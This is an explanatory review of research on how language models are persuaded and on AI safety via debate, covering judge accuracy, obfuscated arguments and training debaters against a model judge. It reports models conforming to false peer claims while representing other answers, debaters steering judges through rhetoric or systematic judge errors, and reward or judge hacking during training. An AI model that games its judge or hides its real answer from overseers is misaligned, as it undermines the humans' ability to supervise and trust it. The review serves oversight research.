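For the last column of the table, Sun and colleagues changed which tokens these heads attended to, but not the information the heads could copy from those tokens. This restored most of the effect, so the appeal affects the heads mainly by changing where they attend. The heads then copy whichever option is there.

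The outputs of the Llama head fall into four clusters, one for each option. When an appeal succeeded, the output jumped from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's cluster. When it failed, the output stayed where it was. The paper concludes that persuasion isn't a gradual loss of confidence. That may be true of this head, but the experiment only compared the output with a full appeal to the output with none, and the researchers dropped cases in which two options were nearly tied. Adding the appeal one sentence at a time would test whether the change is gradual.

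What redirects the head is close to a single number attached to each option, which the paper calls the routing feature. The weight an option receives depends roughly on

attention score of an option = strength of the head's search × option's routing value

The first term is the same for all four options, so the option with the highest routing value gets the most attention. To test this, the researchers erased the routing values and then set a high one on an option of their choosing. The models picked that option 56% (Llama) to 90% (Qwen3) of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The same change in a random direction had no effect.

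The routing values depend on heads in earlier layers, which process the appeal. To find these heads, the researchers replaced the name of the wrong answer in each appeal with a vague phrase, such as "a person" for Christopher Columbus, and kept the versions that no longer fooled the model. Swapping eight early heads between the original and edited appeals moved the probability of the correct answer 12% to 72% of the way from its value under one appeal to its value under the other, depending on the model and the direction of the swap.

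The paper calls the words these heads attend to "persuasive keywords", but the ones it tested are names of the wrong answer, not emotive or authoritative language. When the researchers replaced the names with recognisable descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the share of correct answers that the appeals overturned fell by 13 to 27 percentage points, to between 21% and 39%. The same middle-layer heads still had the largest effects. Much of an appeal's persuasive effect therefore seems to come from naming an answer, as it did with Hu and Qu's unattributed lines.

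### What the heads reveal about reasoning

The head that settles the letter only copies, but this doesn't show that persuasion bypasses reasoning, because the head can copy the result of good reasoning as easily as bad. Sun and colleagues checked this with BBQ, a benchmark in which a question can't be answered until an extra passage supplies the evidence. They took the output of the same heads from runs with the evidence and put it into runs without it. The model then gave the supported answer in 45% of cases for Llama, 47% for Gemma and 40% for OLMo, but in at most 6% for either Qwen3 head. At least in the first three models, warranted and unwarranted changes of answer pass through the same heads, so activity in these heads can't be used to distinguish a sound argument from a false appeal.

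The main experiment also gave the models little room to reason, because they had to reply with a single letter. In tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues, writing out the steps improved models' judgements of validity the most. The swaps covered only cases in which a false appeal had worked, between 142 and 483 of 1,179 pairs of question and appeal, depending on the model. They explain how those appeals succeeded but provide little evidence about how a model resists one.

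Restoring the correct answer by inserting activations from another run doesn't settle whether the belief changed. Those activations come from a run in which the model never saw the appeal, so they supply the answer from outside. Evidence that the persuaded model still had the answer, or part of it, must come from the persuaded run.

### A premise that nobody stated

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such evidence. They first tried to read a model's own answer from its activations while it stated a different one. To check the method, they used cases where a coordinator had told the model to report a letter other than the one it preferred. The method failed this check, ranking the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases.

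The researchers then used questions that need an unstated intermediate step. A typical question would ask which country Marie Curie's birthplace is in. To answer Poland, a model has to work out Warsaw, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The model first answered alone, and then three scripted peers all gave the same wrong country. As the model began its second answer, the researchers applied a "Jacobian lens", which turns a middle layer's activations into a ranking of the words the model is close to producing. The premise score is how often the intermediate place ranks in the top 100, out of at least 128,000 tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated place.

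The researchers then repeated the second round, replacing the model's first answer with "(answer submitted)". The premise scores in the table cover only the cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
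| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Three of the four models still represented the original premise while stating the group's answer. Llama showed almost no trace of it until the researchers hid its first answer. Ni and Zou call these models silent dissenters, but they claim only that the models represent the premise, not that they believe it.

The caution is justified because the premise also appeared when the model had never answered before, so the model can compute it afresh from the question still in the prompt. A model that computes "Warsaw" while writing "Italy" may no longer believe the answer is Poland. Models that switched to the peers' answer also represented a place associated with that answer.

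A model's activations can also contain information that barely affects its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, a simple classifier could usually tell from Qwen3.5-9B's activations whether the prompt described a peer as a professor or as a member of the public. That description multiplied the odds of the model giving the peer's answer by only about 1.08.

A stronger test is to push the activations towards the premise and see whether the original answer returns. The researchers picked the most effective setting after seeing the results. At that setting, the original answer returned in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated place. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The push did nothing in Gemma or Llama. So there is evidence only in the Qwen models that the premise could still lead to the original answer.

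A low premise score is even less informative. When a coordinator told the models to state a given wrong answer whatever they believed, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. That instruction gives a model no reason to change its mind, so the score may have fallen because the models no longer needed to work out the answer.

Reading the premise didn't help groups choose better answers either. When three copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on the lens readings was right 69% to 79% of the time after one round, compared with 71% to 81% for a vote on the stated answers.

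### Why hiding an answer matters so much

Qwen3.5-4B had the same knowledge whether or not its first answer was visible, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the jump from 8% to 89% when that answer was hidden. The visible answer had anchored the model. Llama showed the opposite effect, so hiding earlier answers doesn't make every model easier to sway.

Ni tested whether the anchor has to be the model's own. Before giving Qwen3.5-27B wrong advice, Ni replayed a correct worked answer that the model had written earlier. The replay helped the model keep the correct answer, whether the prompt presented it as the model's own or as another participant's. Replaying a wrong answer also made the mistake harder to correct. Given a note with only the correct option, the model corrected its mistake 23% of the time, compared with 80% without the replay.

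*Who Convinced Whom?* found that ownership does matter. It swapped the labels on two conflicting responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own and vice versa. In three smaller models, labeling a response as the model's own raised the odds that the model gave that response's answer by a factor of 2 to 4. The two results may be compatible, since Ni's prompts contained one worked answer and these contained two competing ones, so the label could have more influence on which answer the model gave.

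### The opposite mismatch

Silent dissenters state the wrong answer while still representing the right premise. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports models that do roughly the reverse. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the experimenters asked each of the remaining copies the question separately and kept its reply out of the discussion.

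When three copies of a model pushed a false answer in a discussion, the other copies gave that answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their messages, averaged over six models. In one discussion, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called a false claim about a painter's birthplace "particularly interesting" and asked for more detail, although it had already given the false birthplace as fact when asked in private.

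Most of the shift toward the false answer occurred with just one copy pushing it. By the last round, 0.6% of the honest copies gave the false answer in private when no copy was pushing it, 44.8% when one was, and 60.5% when three were.

Ni and Zou's models had to commit to an answer by completing a statement, while participants in the other study's open discussion could comment on a claim without accepting it. Of the turns followed by a false private answer, 37% ignored the claim and 21% hedged. Someone monitoring a discussion could reasonably count these as hidden agreement, because the messages wouldn't show that the model was about to give a false answer. But the private answer doesn't show that the model's belief changed either, because the recent discussion is still in its prompt. Asking again in a new conversation without that discussion would show whether the false answer lasts.

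### Who caused the change

*Who Convinced Whom?* traced influence to particular messages by preventing the model from attending to them. Blocking disagreeing peers' messages removed all of their influence in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of that model's layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of attending back to it, and the experimenters couldn't block the summary. An account of persuasion based only on attention heads, like that of Sun and colleagues, would therefore miss part of how persuasion works in such models.

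Within a group, the cause was usually the side that started with more votes. When three copies began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The paper converts the resulting loss of independence into a number of voters:

effective independent voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation between the copies' being right)

Three copies of a model count as three voters if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where they initially disagreed, the copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone for as long.

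### Whether the stated reasons explain it

A model that changes its answer in a debate usually writes out its reasons first, so the reasons seem to have caused the change. To check this, *Who Convinced Whom?* made models choose an option after reading their peers' messages but before writing anything. The table shows how often that option matched the new answer they then gave.

| Model | Changes after reading peers | Changes after reconsidering alone |
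|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate, then, the model was already leaning toward its new answer before it gave any reasons, so it didn't need the written reasoning to reach that answer. In the rest, the reasoning may have made the difference. The figures are lower for models working alone, which suggests that the reasoning matters more when there is no peer to follow.

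An early decision may still be a reasoned one, because the model has already read its peers' reasoning, which can influence it more than their bare answers do. So the experiment casts doubt on the model's own explanation of why it changed, but leaves open whether the peers' arguments were good enough to justify the change.

Statements of agreement can be just as poor a guide to whether a belief changed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* had small committees discuss opinion questions and told members to be friendly or hostile. Friendly members strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies, and hostile members did so in 10% to 19%. Yet members ended with the option they started with in at least 92% of comparisons. Ordering one member to oppose another only raised the share of recipients who changed their option from 6.4% to 7.7%.

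Explicit concessions were more informative. When a GPT-5.6 model strongly agreed with a peer who had just criticised its position, it switched options every time. In committees of models from different developers, members who conceded this way switched 55% of the time, though each kind of committee produced only 16 to 20 such concessions.

An argument can also weaken a model's support for its reasons without changing its answer. Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier statement of its position from 1 to 7, after either a peer's argument or neutral text of similar length. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, the rating averaged 5.8 after the argument and 6.7 after the neutral text, while the probability of the option it had chosen stayed at 91%. Much of that stability came from the model having already answered. The option it went on to hold had a probability of 46% when the model had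 seen only the question, and 93% once its own answer was in the conversation.

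## Using a model as the judge of a debate

A judge that knows less than the debaters can still reach the right verdict if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. The central claim of Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They left the question of where this holds to experiments.

We might expect the honest debater to win because a lie has to fit everything around it. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. The honest debater says it shows a cat, and the liar says it shows a dog. When the honest debater says that a small green patch is the cat's eye, the liar says that it is grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue past the edge of the patch, so the liar needs another lie. The disagreement narrows to a single pixel, which the honest debater shows to the judge,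 who can settle it without having to recognise a cat.

Irving and colleagues tested debate without words. The judge was a small program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two game-playing programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images. But neither program could fake a pixel, and the dishonest one had to name its digit in advance. When it could switch digits during the game, the honest program won on only 74.4%. People and chatbots can invent evidence and change their positions, so an experiment with language needs its own rules against both.

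### What a fair test needs

A high score after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped. An experimenter needs several checks:

- The judge also answers before the debate, since it may already know the answer.
- Every debate runs in both speaking orders, so that a preference for the first or last speaker cancels out.
- Both sides write about the same amount.
- The same judge also hears a lone consultant who argues for the right answer half the time. If the judge does equally well with the consultant, the opponent added nothing.
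- The judge's starting accuracy leaves room to improve. A judge that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points.

### Judges who could not read the story

The 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues passes all of these checks. Its judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read, so random guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge had | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
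|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when given the full story, so debate closed more than half of the gap between having no information about the story and reading it.

The experiment also tested the premise about lying. Khan and colleagues rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which

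P(a debater wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

On this task, models had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters. Part of the right answer's advantage may have come from the debaters' training in honesty, because models that had to argue for a wrong answer often conceded. A model trained to deceive might concede less often.

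The accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts also depended heavily on verified quotations. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, since a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right. Verdicts were more accurate when the judge saw only quotations than when it saw quotations and arguments together, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the prose because people find bare quotations hard to follow. They expect debate to work only where debaters can point to evidence that the judge can trust.

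Even with quotations, the model judges had faults. Some accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments in a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words. Swapping the positions of the two answers affected GPT-3.5-Turbo most, but GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes over 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed after the swap. When debates ran beyond two rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell sharply and GPT-4-Turbo's did not improve.

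*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study, used the same kind of reading task with people as debaters. It dropped one of Irving and colleagues' rules, that a judge should vote against any debater caught lying. The rule makes lying very risky. Without it, a debater caught lying can still win if the rest of its case is convincing. Debate still beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it stopped working when GPT-4 took their place. So the debaters' skill also limited how well debate worked. Khan and colleagues found the same when they read the debates that human judges had got wrong. The most common cause of these errors was a weak case for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations.

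### Judges who can see the whole problem

When the judge cannot read the story, debate can help simply by giving it information. In many uses, though, the judge would have all the information and lack only the ability to assess it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this case in 2024 with mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer on its own. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model as the debaters.

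Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate does help. In their version of debate, a strong model writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the first copy explains its solution and there is no critic. No model has to argue for something it thinks is false. This makes the comparison a tougher test of debate than the usual one, where the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes it easier to beat.

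The table shows how much the judge's score changed under debate compared with consultancy. The score is macro F1, which a judge can't raise by approving everything. The last two columns show how often, when its verdict was right, the judge had worked through the solution for itself instead of repeating what the others had said.

| Debaters | Judge | Change in score | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
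|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7 to +14 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +16 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1 point | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0 points | 67% | 53% |

The first row has a range because the gain depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the first three rows, and about equal in the last two. The judges in those two rows also checked less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks the critic's claims. But the same two pairings fell short on both, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

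Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, and rebuttals added nothing. (They may be worth more in training, where a third turn helped once the experimenters had weakened the judge, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports.)

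In the three successful pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. The judge is useful when the critic might lie, but no critic in this experiment tried to.

### People and models as judges of the same claims

Irving and colleagues worried that judges might decide debates based on what they already believe. People tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they like, which psychologists call belief bias. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment addressing this concern, with both people and models as judges.

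One experiment used ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, with ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general view, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed, which made the false statements sound plausible. Every judge chose between the two statements before and after the debate.

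Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The percentages imply that 92 people read a debate and that the number who answered correctly rose by 15.

That gain probably overstates the effect. If a group scores below 50% on a question with two answers and some people guess again, its score will tend to rise toward 50%. The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading anything, which would have measured this rise. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so guessing again would not have raised its score in the same way. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance in groups this small. Two other groups that read a debate provide some support for the effect. They rose from 51% to 58% and from 52% to 63%, but neither rise was statistically significant,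 and the first group's final question was about a different statement.

Across the debate groups that answered about the same statement, human judges who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Combining judges' answers also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

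The models behaved less consistently. The table shows the accuracy of five judges in two versions of the test. In the first, the models answered from their own knowledge. In the second, a system prompt gave them a general belief about the topic, which was true in half of the cases. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Judge | Own knowledge, before | After debate | Prompted belief, before | After debate |
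|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4%* | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

The models had probably learned most of these facts in training, which left debate little room to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2's gain of 5.5 points removed more than a third of its errors, and Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most 7 points. High starting scores don't explain why Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy declined, but that decline was not quite significant (p = .068), and the same model also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with a consultant. Its accuracy may drop whether it reads arguments for one side or both, in which case the problem isn't specific to debate. The clearest failure was a small model, Gemma-3-4B, which fell from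 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

The title contrasts how the accuracy of people and models changed, not how accurate they were. The five model judges in the table finished with at least 79% accuracy when they used their own knowledge, while the people finished with 58%. A developer would still get more right answers from the models on questions like these.

Prompted beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones. The system prompt told each judge to answer from a given point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model has to decide which instruction matters more. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time with a false belief and 91% with a true one. Afterwards the figures were 8% and 93%, so the debate moved its answers further toward the assigned belief in both cases, which looks more like role-playing than judging. Gemini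 2.5 Pro with a false belief did improve, from 4% to 20%. The differences between models may reflect how each one interprets the prompt, and they are weak evidence of whether a model would give up a mistake of its own.

A result from panels of judges seems to count against the premise about lying. The judges on each panel discussed the debate after it ended. The table covers judges who disagreed with most of their panel.

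| Panel | Right judges who gave in | Wrong judges who corrected themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from five models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues' panels of judges clearly showed conformity. In panels of three copies, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of the minority gave way. In panels of identical judges, a lone right judge was more likely to give in than a lone wrong one, even though the right judges were more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive, but the evidence is thin. The difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the judges' confidence (p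 = .22), and it reversed in the mixed panels. The wrong judges were also following a prompt that told them what to believe, and some may have followed it more firmly.

Mixed panels may be better because their members make different mistakes. But Carro and colleagues also gave these members different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, which could explain the benefit.

### Judges with strong opinions about COVID-19

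In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong existing views as judges. Half accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They assessed claims, such as ones about cloth masks, after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The debaters and the consultant all had reference material to cite.

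Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The gain is smaller than the one Carro and colleagues found, but this is better evidence that debate works better than consultancy for people, because there were 448 sessions of each kind and the two groups started with similar accuracy.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came mainly from judges with mainstream views. They corrected about the same share of their wrong answers after a debate (43%) as after a consultancy (42%), but they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Selectivity, the correction rate minus the abandonment rate, was therefore about 30 points with debate and 6 with consultancy. The opponent helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. When a consultant argued unopposed against a right answer, mainstream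 judges kept that answer only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptical judges. For sceptical judges, the overall advantage of debate was too small to distinguish from chance.

Rahman and colleagues also tried model judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debate, about the same as human judges, and 78.5% when it played a person with a given background and the debaters were given that background. The paper presents such judges as promising supervisors, but it reports only their final accuracy, so we can't tell how accurate they were before the debate. GPT-4o was both debater and judge, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

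### Rhetoric and speaking order

A clever presentation may affect the verdict even when an opponent can expose false claims. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) with debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. The experimenters then rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of one side, which could be either, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or anchoring, which means placing information early so that it affects how readers interpret what follows. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and said which suspect they thought was guilty.

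Rewriting one side's case moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar effects, from 7 to 11 points, though none was statistically significant on its own.

Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues had six models judge every rewritten debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and jargon or padding chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect. A debater that learns to win before a model judge would select its arguments in much the same way, so the selection is realistic in that respect. The result also suggests that tricks found by testing on models also work on people.

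The longer rewrite had the largest estimated effect, but it also added a supporting reason. Some of the judges who saw it may have been responding to that reason rather than to the length. Style could also easily affect the verdicts in these debates, since people were right only about half the time.

Participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Participants who explained their verdict with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Asking judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, but participants may have mentioned it mainly in the stories where it clearly pointed to the culprit.

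Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric, though differences between the stories could also explain the result. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. That debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the mysteries in the first pair may have been easier. Every debate should run in both orders to separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

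Speaking order can also favour the debater who goes last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate moral and other disputed questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won well over half of the debates in five of the six pairings. The second speaker reads the other's argument before writing its own and has the last word, so it may have won some debates by replying better. Most recent experiments avoid the problem by having both debaters write each turn at the same time.

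### Debaters who believe their side

The same 2025 experiment tested whether a debater is more persuasive when it believes what it says. The premise about lying suggests that it should be, because lying ordinarily means asserting what you think is false. A debater that sincerely believes a false answer is not lying, and it may argue for that answer as well as an honest debater argues for a true one.

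Carro and colleagues first recorded each model's own view on 145 questions, such as whether duty should come before just punishment. They kept only questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after a rewording. All four models won more often when they defended their own view. But GPT-5-chat rated the arguments a model wrote for its own view as less clear and less relevant than those the same model wrote against it. The arguments against the model's view also contained more evidence.

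Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief takes more work, as lying does for people, and so produces more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that the judge already favoured one side. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing. Models from different companies often share moral views, so a debater defending its own view was probably defending Haiku's as well, and could win against a better argument. To test this, an experimenter could look only at questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

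The result shows that a judge's verdict can conflict with a rating of argument quality, even when models produce both. It can't show whether belief helps a judge find the truth, because the questions have no right answers.

### Limits in theory

Debate also has theoretical support. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, but it can require the debater to split its total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. The opponent picks that half, the debater splits it again, and after about 40 splits they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest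 amount of memory, however long it takes.

The procedure works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes obfuscated arguments, where the opponent can't do this. Imagine an argument of 200 steps with one false step that neither debater can find. The opponent is sure that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step is false, with a 1 in 200 chance of being right. If it guesses wrong, the judge finds nothing wrong with the step and rules for the false conclusion. If the judge instead ruled against every argument that might hide a false step, it would also reject long arguments that are sound.

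In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and the prover may then dispute an estimate. An honest estimator can succeed without finding the false step, as long as the prover can't show that its probabilities are too high or too low. The guarantee requires that the main conclusion not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, which may not be true of a long argument in which every step matters.

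Both protocols also assume that the judge gets the final small question right. Random mistakes are manageable because several judges can vote. Systematic mistakes are more serious because a debater can steer toward them. If a judge is always wrong about the same 1% of simple claims, a dishonest debater who can reduce each dispute to one of them could still win most debates. In a 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues call for solutions to this problem, known as judge hacking. They suggest diverse juries, whose members are less likely to make the same mistakes.

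In the digit experiment, the judge's mistakes were spread over many digits when the pixels were random, but when a liar chose the pixels, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not point to the empty space where the rest of an 8 should have been. Average accuracy on ordinary debates would not have shown this weakness.

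A judge can reach the correct verdict in a debate and still be swayed on something nobody debated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements and can choose among them for reasons of its own. In a debate over whether a hospital should replace its scanners, for example, the winner might cite true examples of faults that all come from one manufacturer. The judge would rule correctly on the scanners but also form a low opinion of that company.

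Holland and colleagues measure this side effect as the information that the debate gives the judge about a hidden matter Q:

disclosure = uncertainty about Q before the debate − uncertainty about Q after it

They apply it to a protocol in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation and the other may challenge any report. The judge checks a challenged report by sampling. Sampling is never exact, so the judge has to accept reports that are slightly off, and a debater can push each report a little up or down without losing. The information this reveals about Q grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the size of the push. Comparing reports over several rounds would expose a consistent push in one direction, but it would give the judge more work.

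This result is about a mathematical protocol, and it measures what a transcript reveals, not what a judge comes to believe. An experimenter could look for the effect in ordinary debates by asking judges, after they give a verdict, about matters the verdict did not depend on.

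## Training debaters against a model judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training is a harder test of a judge than evaluating finished debates. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a judge supplies the reward, training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including arguments it approves by mistake.

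Suppose a judge wrongly approves any solution that calls its last step "well known", and 1% of wrong solutions use the phrase. In a test on finished debates, this weakness barely lowers the judge's accuracy. But in training, a wrong solution earns full reward only if it uses the phrase, so debaters learn to use it more often. Rewards then rise while the verdicts get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

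### Debaters and consultants trained to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on the kind of reading task Khan and colleagues used, where the judge can't see the story. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and the experimenters continued the debate from each. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the experimenters had first tuned on human verdicts because the untuned version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

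During training, the debater's win rate against other saved versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained in the same way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Debaters and consultants learned different quoting habits. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though the drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated material from its first. The consultant's methods also worked less reliably on other judges. Across saved versions of the models, debaters' win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, while consultants' correlated at 0.51.

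Training with an opponent seems to make tricks less effective, but rebuttal added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. With a single consultant, it was right 68% of the time.

The experimenters chose which answers these debaters argued for, so training could improve the model's arguments but couldn't teach it to find better answers.

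### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

In August 2026, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which the model had to find its own answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. The trained model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

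The trained model plays two roles, and each round of training goes as follows:

1. As the solver, the model reasons in private and then writes a solution ending in an answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
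5. Training updates the model in both roles.

The rewards add up to one, so each role gains only at the other's expense. The researchers kept the answer key out of this loop and used it only to measure the results. For comparison, they ran one version without the critic, so that the judge saw only the solution, and another with the answer key in place of the judge. The table shows the solver's highest accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

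| What set the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The paper expresses the benefit of debate as the share of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key that debate closed:

gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

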